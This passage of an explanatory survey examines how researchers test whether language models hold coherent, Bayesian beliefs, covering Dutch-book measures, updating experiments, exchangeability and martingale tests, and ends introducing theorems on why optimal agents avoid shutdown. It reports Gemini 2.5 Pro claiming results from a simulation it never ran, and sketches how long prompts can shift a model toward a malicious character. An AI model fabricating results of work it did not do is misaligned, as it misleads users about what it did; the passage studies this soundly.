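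V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

V is 0 when p + q = 1. They counted a violation only if V was at least 0.01, roughly its value when p and q are 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1. Even with this tolerance, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on an event and its opposite in 58 percent of cases on one set of questions and 52 percent on another.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per unit of total stake:

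ℓ = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against it), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. In the weather example, the bookmaker gains 0.1 on two bets with a stake of 1 each, so ℓ is 0.05. ℓ also measures how far the stated probabilities are from being coherent, which is more useful for setting a tolerance. Moving each probability by at most ℓ can make the whole set coherent, and no smaller limit works. In the example, moving 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.5 to 0.45 is enough.

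Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 for an event and its opposite have the same ℓ as 0.5 and 0.6, namely 0.05, but their V is about 0.057, more than five times as large. A tester concerned with rare events may prefer V, because a gap of a few percentage points matters more when the true probability is close to zero.

Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and treated each combination of one, two or three ranges as an event, which gave 14 events. The models answered each question in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date.

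The average ℓ ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For an average stock and date, some coherent distribution lay within about 0.2 percentage points of all of GPT-OSS-120B's answers, while the nearest one for Mistral was about 20 points away on at least one answer. Most tolerances would accept the first result and reject the second. Andrews and Sarkar note that rounding to four decimal places could produce an ℓ of at most 0.00005, so rounding doesn't explain GPT-OSS-120B's violations. Random variation doesn't explain them either, because 95 percent of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions and averaging the repetitions reduced the violations only a little.

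The size of the violations depended heavily on how the questions were asked. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one query, ℓ fell almost to the level of rounding error. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced ℓ, but asking about two less closely related events together increased it. Irrelevant remarks from the user, such as a mention of a phone battery at 70 percent, also increased ℓ. The largest increases came from a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent and from a statement of optimism. Even the sensible instruction to start from how often each range occurred in the past 60 days made the answers less coherent.

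The choice of events also matters. Adding questions can raise ℓ but never lower it, so it is unfair to compare one model's ℓ on 14 events with another's on 30. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of the same size to separate the effect of logical links from the number of questions. Sets whose events had to add up exactly, across two stocks or two days, had an ℓ higher by 0.001 and 0.002 on average.

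### Updating on evidence

A model could give coherent probabilities at every moment and still change them wrongly when it learns something. Bayes' rule says that the odds of one hypothesis against another should change by a factor equal to the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, turned this into a measure called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. For hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, they computed

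expected update = ln( P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂) )

observed update = ln( P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) ) − ln( P(c₁) / P(c₂) )

In one example, the two hypotheses were that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or that it is William Shakespeare, and the evidence was that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The test takes every probability from the model's own token probabilities, so it needs no outside answer. The coefficient is the correlation between the two updates over 6,460 such combinations.

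The measure of how consistently a model updates with Bayes' rule was above zero for every model and rose with size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters. Across models, its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.906. Imran and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models update more consistently with the rule.

A correlation ignores scale, so a model whose updates were all a third of the right size would still get a perfect coefficient of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also reported the slope of observed on expected updates, which should be 1 and was between about 0.3 and 0.5 for the models in their main table. At a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only about 3. Errors in measuring the expected updates would also flatten the slope, so they may explain some of the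 shortfall. The study covers only models that had no further training after pretraining, all of them small by current standards. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the measure to models playing games over many rounds. In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than the beliefs they stated in words, but this agreement with the rule deteriorated as the games went on.

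Filbry and colleagues tested newer models in two settings. In the first, based on the game 20 Questions, a model asked up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify one of 40 animals. After each answer, it rated how well each animal on its list of candidates fitted everything it had learned. To test whether the model was self-consistent, the researchers compared these ratings with what its own probabilities for each answer implied. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for a penguin and 0.3 for a cat, and starts with equal odds for the two, then after a "yes" it should give the penguin 75 percent.

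The second, ProteinWorld, has an outside answer. The prompt describes eight invented proteins, their hidden attributes, and six experiments that reveal something about those attributes, with the probability distribution for each. The model receives the results and states the probability of each protein. Filbry and colleagues scored it by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the correct posterior:

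KL = Σ p_correct × ln( p_correct / p_model )

KL is 0 when the two distributions match, and it becomes very large if the model nearly rules out a protein that is still likely. In a simple example with four proteins, the correct probabilities after one experiment were 0.967 and 0.033 for two of them and almost zero for the rest. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 and 0.357, a KL of about 0.32. With reasoning, it gave exactly the correct numbers.

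That example is typical. Without reasoning, all five models that Filbry and colleagues tested moved away from the correct posterior after a few pieces of evidence in both settings. They ended up giving the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an agent that used Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments did. With reasoning on, the three models that supported it gave nearly exact posteriors in the simple version of ProteinWorld. They also improved in 20 Questions, where Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to 10 questions.

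In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the likelihoods, so the model has to estimate them by random simulation. The table shows one case, with the KL divergence calculated from the rounded probabilities.

| Protein | Correct | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
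| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0 | 0.266 |
| KL | 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.001 |

Using reasoning alone, Gemini identified the need for a simulation, then reported results from one it had not run. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it ruled out two proteins that together had a 42 percent chance of being right. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero whatever evidence comes later. With a tool for running code, Gemini wrote a correct simulation and came very close to the right answer. Gemma identified that it had no code tool and did not invent results.

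These results are good evidence that a reasoning model can apply Bayes' rule when a prompt supplies every distribution and asks for a posterior. They are weaker evidence that the model updates this way when nobody asks for probabilities, which it must do for a theorem about Bayesian agents to apply to it.

An update can also follow Bayes' rule and still lead to worse results. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) had models take in evidence in different ways and measured how far their updates departed from Bayes' rule. Some ways gave nearly Bayesian updates. Others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and these often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models assign wrong probabilities to the evidence. Suppose two news reports copy the same source, and each seems to favour a hypothesis by 4 to 1. A model that wrongly treats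 them as independent will reach 16 to 1 by exact Bayesian updating. A cruder rule that reacts less to the second report will end up closer to the correct 4 to 1.

### Which system passes or fails

Whether the premise holds depends on where the tester draws the boundary of the agent.

| What the tester treats as the agent | Result |
|---|---|
| A model, with a new conversation for each question | Violations in over half of scenarios for almost every model and rule (Filbry and colleagues) |
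| A model within one conversation | Violations in 3 of 30 scenarios for Gemini and 1 of 30 for Gemma (Filbry and colleagues) |
| A model without reasoning, updating on evidence | Posteriors far from correct after a few experiments (Filbry and colleagues) |
| A model with reasoning | Nearly exact where a formula exists (Filbry and colleagues) |
| A model with reasoning and code | Close to correct where no formula exists (Filbry and colleagues) |

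The right choice depends on the theorem's conclusion. If the worry is that a trader could exploit a model, the first row matters, because the trader can start as many new conversations as they like. If the theorem is about an agent doing a long task in one context with tools, the last two rows are more relevant, as is the evidence that updates get worse over many rounds.

Many agents now consist of several models that divide up the work, and their combined probabilities can be incoherent even if each model's own are coherent. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, gives an example in which four specialist models each judged one of four sectors on the question of which would produce the largest stock market debut by an American AI startup in 2026. Each model gave a reasonable-looking probability, but the four added up to 2.50. Testing each model separately would not have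 revealed the problem.

Kotawala proves that coherent parts are guaranteed to give a coherent whole only if no logical constraint links one part's questions to another's. He corrected four mid-tier models' answers to 1,876 sets of related questions so that each model's own answers were coherent, then combined them. The combined answers were incoherent in 33 to 94 percent of sets, counting any nonzero incoherence, as Filbry and colleagues do. Giving the models search results, telling them how the questions fit together, and asking another model to combine the answers either failed to help or increased the incoherence. Applying a mathematical correction to the combined answers did work. Averaging all the models' corrected answers also avoids the problem, but requires every model to answer every question.

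### Coherence and calibration

Calibration compares stated probabilities with outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Developers often report calibration, but it doesn't test whether the forecaster's beliefs fit a single probability distribution.

A tester can ask six questions about a race with three horses: whether each horse will win, and whether each will lose. One horse wins and two lose, so exactly three of the six answers are yes, and a forecaster that always says 50 percent is perfectly calibrated on these questions. But it gives the three horses a combined 150 percent chance of winning, so a bookmaker can sell it a ticket on each horse for a total of 1.5, and the tickets will return exactly 1. If the tester drops the three questions about losing, the forecaster is badly calibrated, because only a third of the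 events it gave 50 percent happen.

A forecaster can also be coherent but make bad forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one that is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150 percent. A third property is accuracy, which forecasters often measure with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, note that models fine-tuned for forecasting can be accurate but poorly calibrated.

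More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91, though some models may have seen the outcomes in training. Paleka and colleagues found correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 for their combined checks, depending on the questions and the measure. The check on an event and its opposite predicted accuracy poorly, with a correlation of −0.36 in one case. The check on conditional probabilities predicted it much better, with correlations of up to 0.92. A forecaster that always answers 50 percent passes the check on opposites but fails the conditional check, which requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B).

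The correlation between consistency and accuracy may only mean that better models do better on both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them consistent, the forecasts did better on the consistency checks used in the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and they became no more accurate. Improving calibration doesn't ensure coherence. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, found that common methods of reducing calibration error left violations of the probability rules unchanged. Models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31 percent of the time. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that methods of estimating a model's confidence can score well on calibration and still give different results when the tester rewords the prompt.

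Matta and colleagues also trained a model with a penalty for each Dutch book that its answers allowed. This improved its coherence more than training on the Brier score, including on questions unlike those in training. But developers who train a model this way can no longer treat the same checks as independent evidence. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better, and suggest using an adversary to search for questions the model is likely to fail.

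## Testing whether in-context learning is Bayesian inference

A model may apply Bayes' rule when a prompt asks it for probabilities but not when it learns a task from a few examples. Testers can check this without asking the model to state its beliefs, because its predictions show how it used the examples.

### Examples as evidence about a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a language model treats the examples in a prompt as evidence about a hidden task. They assume that each training document has a consistent pattern, which they call its concept. In short biographies, for example, a nationality usually follows a name, and an occupation follows the nationality. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. If a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German"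 and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model can infer the concept the examples share and complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

In symbols, the model averages over concepts, weighting each by its posterior probability:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Suppose only two concepts fit the prompt, "name, then nationality" and "name, then occupation", and they are equally likely at first. If each example is four times as probable under the nationality concept, five examples make that concept 1,024 times as likely as the other, which then hardly affects the prediction. Xie and colleagues proved that as the number of examples grows, the model's most probable completion becomes the right one.

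Their proof assumes that every training document was generated by a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. It also assumes that the language model has learned the distribution of training documents exactly, that the prompt's concept occurred in training, and that this concept differs enough from the others to outweigh the mismatch between training documents and a prompt made of unrelated examples. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, the result doesn't show that models perform Bayesian inference on arbitrary prompts.

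If models followed Bayes' rule when learning in context, theorems could predict how they respond to long prompts. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its own framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompts trigger it with a probability that rises with prompt length. For example, a model might act as a mixture of a helpful character with a prior of 99.9 percent and a malicious one with a prior of 0.1 percent. If each sentence of a prompt is twice as probable under the malicious character, ten sentences multiply that character's odds by 1,024, to slightly better than even. If the model's log-odds moved only a third as far, the malicious character would have a probability of about 1 percent after the same prompt. The length a dangerous prompt needs therefore depends on how closely the model follows Bayes' rule.

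### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

To check for Bayesian prediction, testers can use de Finetti's theorem. In symbols, if a model's predictions are exchangeable for sequences of every length, some prior π over a hidden quantity θ satisfies

p(z₁, …, zₙ) = ∫ p(z₁ | θ) × … × p(zₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ

The product inside the integral means the model treats the observations as independent once θ is known. Any distribution of this form is also exchangeable, because the product is the same in any order. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) conclude in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that, for independent draws from a fixed source, a model predicts like a Bayesian who knows the draws are independent if and only if its predictions are exchangeable.

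The testable claim is that when the data are independent draws, the model treats them as independent. The restriction to independent draws matters because any language model assigns a probability to every text, and its next-token predictions are the conditional probabilities that follow, so every language model trivially conditions correctly on its own prior. Sensitivity to order doesn't by itself rule out Bayesian inference either, since a Bayesian who thinks a coin is wearing down should care about the order of the flips.

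A good test therefore includes a case where order should matter. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, shuffling the earlier trials in each prompt 50 times and measuring how much the predictions varied. The predictions hardly varied in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, since the order of earlier trials carries no information there, but they did vary, as they should, in a task where each offer depends on the person's previous answer.

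### The martingale property

A martingale is a sequence whose next value, on average, equals its current value. An exchangeable forecaster's predictions form a martingale when it generates further observations itself. Suppose a coin has landed heads 35 times in 50 flips, and a Bayesian starts with a uniform prior, under which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The forecast for flip 51 is

(35 + 1) / (50 + 2) = 36/52 ≈ 0.692

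Now the Bayesian draws flip 51 at random from this forecast and treats the result as real. After heads, the next forecast is 37/53 (0.698), and after tails it is 36/53 (0.679). The average, weighted by how likely each result was, is (36/52)(37/53) + (16/52)(36/53) = 36/52, the same as before. This holds at every step, so the average forecast for flip 75 is also 0.692. The forecast in a single run can differ from this average. It is 0.737 if 20 of the 24 generated flips are heads, and 0.632 if 12 are.

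If a model's average forecast for flip 75 were 0.75, it would have become more confident in heads from flips it generated itself. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination. They illustrate the danger with a clinical trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a company uses a language model to generate the other 50 results, a model without the martingale property can change the trial's expected result without any new patient data.

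The martingale property is necessary for exchangeability but not sufficient. *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (2022) gives exponential smoothing as a counterexample. For coin flips, each new forecast could be 90 percent of the old forecast plus 10 percent of the latest result, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. If the next flip is generated with probability f of heads, where f is the current forecast, the new forecast averages 0.9f + 0.1f = f, so the property holds. But starting from 0.5, heads then tails gives 0.495, while tails then heads gives 0.505. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) notes that an exchangeable forecaster's prediction depends only on the number of flips and the number of heads, so both orders would have to give the same forecast.

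Shuffling the flips in the prompt isn't enough either, because a rule that raises its forecast by one point after every flip, whatever the result, passes any shuffling test. The table compares four rules.

| Forecasting rule | Same forecast if the flips are reordered | Average forecast stays the same | Forecast settles on the coin's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| (heads + 1) / (flips + 2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
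| Exponential smoothing | No | Yes | No |
| One point higher after every flip | Yes | No | No |
| Always 70 percent | Yes | Yes | Only if the bias is 70 percent |

If a rule for predicting coin flips meets the first two conditions after every possible history, it is exchangeable, so de Finetti's theorem applies to it. The last rule meets both because it is Bayesian, but its prior puts all its probability on one bias, so it never learns. The third condition therefore has to be checked separately. Exponential smoothing fails it because old flips lose their weight. On a fair coin, its forecast keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, however many flips it sees.

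It would be surprising if a trained model passed a test of exchangeability exactly. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) notes that, outside a few well-known cases, statisticians find it hard to construct exchangeable forecasting rules even deliberately.

### The 2024 test on coin flips

Falck and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B, all released by the end of 2023. Their prompt described independent flips of a coin with an unknown bias and listed the results as 0s and 1s. In the main experiment, the prompt contained 50 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the model generated 25 or 100 more. The researchers sampled 200 continuations for each setting, shuffling the 50 observed flips each time.

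They computed two statistics. The first is the share of 1s in the first half of the continuations minus the share in the second half, which should be zero on average. The second compares how strongly a flip is related to the next flip and to later ones. Their null model was a Bayesian model with a uniform prior. They generated the same number of continuations from it 300 times and took the range that contained 95 percent of the results.

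With continuations of 25 flips, most models fell inside this interval. The main exception was GPT-4, for coins with a bias of 0.3 or 0.5. With 100 flips, models fell outside it more often. When the researchers ran the open models for 1,000 flips after 100 observations, the deviations became severe, with a continual drift towards 1.

The short test was also less sensitive. For a fair coin, 200 continuations of 25 flips give an interval of about ±2.8 percentage points for the difference between halves, while 200 continuations of 100 flips give about ±1.4. If a model's chance of producing a 1 rose by 0.05 points with each flip, the halves would differ by about 0.6 points in the short test and 2.5 points in the long one, so the model would usually pass the short test and fail the long one. The non-significant results on short continuations therefore don't show that the models satisfied the property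 at that length.

Falck and colleagues expected some failures, because nothing in a language model's design enforces the property. A model with a 1 percent chance of departing from Bayesian prediction at each flip would depart at least once in 22 percent of 25-flip continuations and 63 percent of 100-flip continuations. They therefore focused on short continuations and removed outliers before computing the statistics. They also worked out how large a violation is harmless. The posterior variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n observations, so an error in estimating it has to shrink faster. Their plots mark a band of width 0.1/n, which is 0.002 for 50 flips. This tolerance is generous, since it is about half the posterior variance of 0.004 in the case of 35 heads.

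Accumulated errors can't explain all of the failures. In another experiment, the models were given draws from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean. A Bayesian's draws should have a variance greater than 1, since uncertainty about the mean adds to it. GPT-3.5's draws had a variance of 0.711 (95 percent interval 0.680 to 0.742), which no prior over the mean can produce.

### How uncertainty should shrink

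The posterior for a coin's bias has a standard deviation of 0.063 after 35 heads in 50 flips and 0.032 after 140 heads in 200 flips, so four times as much data halves the uncertainty. Falck and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty about a fair coin by generating many continuations and computing how much the share of 1s varied between them.

The spread narrowed more slowly than a Bayesian's for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after a few flips, which an unusual prior can't easily explain. A narrow spread at that point requires a strong prior near the true bias, but such a prior would also keep the spread narrow after many flips, when GPT-3.5's was too wide.

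GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worst overall. They were the only models tested that had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and Falck and colleagues suggest that this training may have made them less Bayesian. Fine-tuning the smallest GPT-3 model on coin flips helped, but the model still failed some of the checks.

### A wrong prior or a wrong update

These results are for old models, and later work has tried to separate a poor prior from poor updating. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models they tested often began with biased priors but updated broadly as Bayes' rule requires, and overcame those priors given enough flips.

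*BayesBench* (2026) found a different failure when it showed models 100 coin flips, one per turn, and compared each forecast with that of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50 percent and larger ones often became far too confident. A biased prior is unlikely to explain a forecast near 0 or 1 after a mix of heads and tails, because a coin that extreme would be very unlikely to produce that mix.

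Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, found a way to test for Bayesian updating that works for many priors at once. In their tasks, a short program produces a sequence, and the model predicts each symbol from the ones before it. If a Bayesian gives the true program a prior weight of w, it assigns the whole sequence a probability of at least w. Its total loss (the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave each correct symbol) therefore can't exceed log₂(1/w) bits. A model that has lost more than 10 bits either gave the true program a prior weight below 1/1,024 or isn't a Bayesian of this kind.

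In 86.7 percent of 23,998 runs, the loss had already passed 10 bits. Ozelim and Zenil point out that this doesn't refute every prior, since the true program could have had an even smaller weight. As the models were given more examples, they also lost the correct answer on about one task for every two they newly solved, compared with one for every nine for the Bayesian reference. More evidence can temporarily mislead a Bayesian learner, but it rarely misled the reference here.

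### Order dependence as a cost

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025, revised 2026), Chlon, Khamis and colleagues accept that language models aren't exchangeable but argue that this matters less than it seems. Developers train and score a model by log loss, the −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. Chlon and colleagues show that a model's extra loss compared with a Bayesian whose prior is correct equals the KL divergence between the Bayesian's predictions and the model's, summed over the sequence. Order dependence increases the loss only by the amount it adds to this sum.

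For data whose order carries no information, they divide the cost into two parts. With b for the Bayesian forecast and q for the model's,

average over orders of KL(b ‖ q in one order) = KL(b ‖ average q) + J

J is the loss added by using the model's forecast from one arbitrary order instead of averaging its forecasts over orders, and it is never negative. For the coin with 35 heads in 50 flips, b is 0.692. Suppose a model forecasts 0.64 when it reads the flips in one order and 0.74 in another. Each forecast has a loss between 0.008 and 0.009 bits, while their average, 0.69, has almost none, so nearly all of the model's loss comes from J.

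Chlon and colleagues tested two older open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B. After 256 flips, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. These figures are weak evidence about whether the models are Bayesian, because after 256 flips a forecaster who reports the share of heads makes almost the same predictions as a Bayesian. The two forecasters differ when data are scarce, since the simple share gives zero probability to a side that hasn't come up yet. After four flips, the averaged forecasts of Qwen 2.5 7B were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian's than to the simple share.

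The order dependence comes from positional encoding, the information a transformer receives about each token's position. When Chlon and colleagues reset the positions for each example in Qwen 2.5 7B, the variance across orders fell by a factor of about 21, and the loss rose slightly. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. The small transformers they trained without positional encoding were exchangeable to within numerical precision.

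### Whether a small cost saves the theorems

A small log loss still allows large differences between forecasts from different orders. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the forecasts from two random orders is at most twice the average KL divergence, in natural-log units. At 0.020 bits, this allows a root-mean-square difference of up to 17 percentage points. In their positional experiment, the variance across orders before the change was 0.0051, a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

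Differences of this size matter for arguments about exploitation. In the coin example, a trader can show the model the flips in one order and buy a ticket on heads from it for 0.64, then show it the flips in the other order and sell it an identical ticket for 0.74. The trader gains 0.10 however the coin lands, although neither forecast adds even 0.01 bits to the model's loss.

Xie and colleagues' conclusion is more robust because it requires only that the most probable completion be right, and a shift of a few points rarely changes which completion is most probable. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, averaging Qwen 2.5 7B's predictions over 16 orders of the examples hardly changed its accuracy. The argument about dangerous prompts is less robust because an attacker chooses the order and will pick the worst one for the developer. In Chlon and colleagues' small transformers, the penalty for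 the worst order they sampled was roughly two to six times the average penalty over orders.

Averaging over orders also doesn't remove drift. Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed flips for every continuation, so their results were already averages, but the models still failed on long continuations. A model's forecast can depend only on the counts of heads and tails and still rise with each flip the model generates.

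The order-averaged forecaster is also not the system that people use. A developer could build it by running the model on many orderings of the same evidence and averaging its predictions, and the theorems might then apply to it. But this makes sense only when the order of the evidence carries no information, which excludes most conversations.

Chlon and colleagues have therefore replaced the original claim, that a model's predictions follow from one prior and Bayes' rule, with a weaker one. They claim that, on certain tasks, the model's prediction loss is only slightly higher than a Bayesian's. This is enough for a theorem about cumulative prediction loss, provided we sum the excess over the length of the task. A constant excess of 0.020 bits per prediction comes to 20 bits after 1,000 predictions. The weaker claim isn't enough for a theorem that treats the model as having a definite posterior.

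### Transformers trained on a known prior

Researchers can't write down the prior that a language model learned from text or calculate the posterior it should have, but they can do both for a small transformer trained on artificial data. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) start from the theorem that the predictor with the lowest possible average log loss is the Bayesian one when each training sequence comes from a freshly drawn hidden task. The theorem doesn't show that a given network will find this predictor, so they tested whether trained networks do.

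In one task, every sequence used a new secret code that paired 20 input symbols with 20 output symbols. After 15 pairs, five outputs remain possible for the next input, and Bayesian inference gives each a probability of 20 percent. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so the network couldn't memorise them. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the uncertainty of the Bayesian prediction to within 0.003 bits on average. In a second task, a hidden Markov model with five states produced the sequence, and the prompt specified its probabilities. The average error was 0.000075 bits for sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training. It rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 observations and 0.029 at 50. These errors are small, but the error at 50 observations is almost 400 times the error at 20, so a network that closely matches Bayesian inference at its training length can get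 steadily worse on longer inputs.

A Bayesian also has to handle new combinations of evidence. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three shuffled tokens. One token showed the value of a hidden cause and the other two showed its effects. Each effect matched the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the set of tokens. If two effects at the 0.9 level agree, the odds are 81 to 1 that the cause matches them.

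For one set of tokens, the researchers never trained the network to predict the cause from both effects, so it had to apply what it had learned from the other sets. Its KL divergence from the exact answer was about ten times as high on these cases as overall, but still far below that of a random baseline. The order of the two effects made no difference beyond the network's normal error.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested whether a transformer behaves like a Bayesian predictor even where that predictor does badly. They trained one transformer on coins whose bias was either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias. On coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first transformer's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, and the corresponding Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits. Feder and Urbanke also gave a transformer sequences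 that broke a rule its training data had always followed. In theory, a Bayesian predictor that assumed the rule would keep losing 2.237 bits per token however long the sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer was losing 2.309 bits per token and the Bayesian predictor 2.299.

*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) gave small transformers and 14 language models examples that broke a simple pattern in a way that a richer rule would explain. The small transformers changed their predictions as Bayesians with their training priors would, but no prior on the richer rule reproduced any of the language models' 126 response curves. After three such examples, the language models made between 9 and 43 percent of the full Bayesian shift in their predictions, whereas a Bayesian that gave the richer rule a prior of 0.5 percent would make over 80 percent of it.

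The most likely reason is the training data. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with Bayes to fail when the data aren't fresh draws from a stable family of sources, because there is then no single Bayesian predictor for training to approach. The small transformers are a useful positive control, since they show that a transformer can pass these tests and that the tests can detect a pass. They provide almost no evidence that a particular language model would pass.

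### Beliefs that drift as a model reads its own answers

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the martingale test on ordinary multiple-choice questions, which are closer than coin flips to what people use language models for. They prompted a model to answer the same question repeatedly in one text, so that each answer became context for the next. Because each answer is a single letter, they could read the probability of every option directly instead of estimating it from samples. If the martingale property holds, the average probability of each option should stay the same from the first answer to the last.

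For Llama 3.1 8B on a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the average probabilities shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues compare this to the warm-up period of a simulation. They tried two remedies. One, which they call answer seeding, starts the list with a few answers to the same question, sampled in separate conversations. The other trains the model so that its early predictions match its later ones. Both reduced the drift, and combining them reduced it most.

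| Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Asked once, in the normal way | 78.0% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers | 50.0% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers after five seed answers | 78.0% | 0.197 |
| The same, after training against drift | 77.0% | 0.067 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right. Asking for repeated answers without seeds cut accuracy from 78 to 50 percent, so part of the early drift may come from the model misinterpreting an unusual request. Adding seeds restored accuracy and reduced the drift but made calibration worse. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing martingale violations doesn't guarantee good calibration.

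Levelling off is also weak evidence of Bayesian prediction. A model could pick its first answer at random according to its probabilities and then repeat it forever. Its average probabilities would never change, so it would pass the martingale test. Its answers would even be exchangeable, because it would act like a Bayesian who is certain that every coin has two identical sides. A language model that tends to copy its recent answers could look stable for the same reason. To distinguish copying from a settled belief, a tester can insert answers the model didn't give and measure how far its predictions follow them.

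A tester who discards the first five answers as a warm-up will miss the early drift and measure a more stable system than the one people use, since most users act on the first answer they get.

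## Testing whether a learned policy is near-optimal

Some theorems about dangerous AI assume that the agent's policy is optimal, or that its regret stays below some limit. A model with accurate beliefs can still violate these assumptions by acting badly on those beliefs. Suppose the best possible policy reaches a goal 80 percent of the time and a model reaches it 72 percent of the time. The model falls short by 8 percentage points, or 10 percent of the best possible rate (1 − 0.72/0.80). Every policy is optimal for some reward, so the tester has to fix the goal before measuring the shortfall.

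The tester also has to decide which goals count. If a model matches the best policy on 99 goals and always fails at the hundredth, which the best policy always reaches, its average regret is 1 percent and its worst-case regret is 100 percent. A premise that limits regret to 10 percent on every goal is false for this model.

### Why optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown

The theorem of Turner and colleagues works by counting reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with a simplified Pac-Man that has three endings, in which the agent dies to a nearby ghost, survives with a cherry, or survives with an apple. There are six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0 points to these endings. Dying is worth the most in two of them, so an optimal agent survives in the other four. The same count holds for any three different values.

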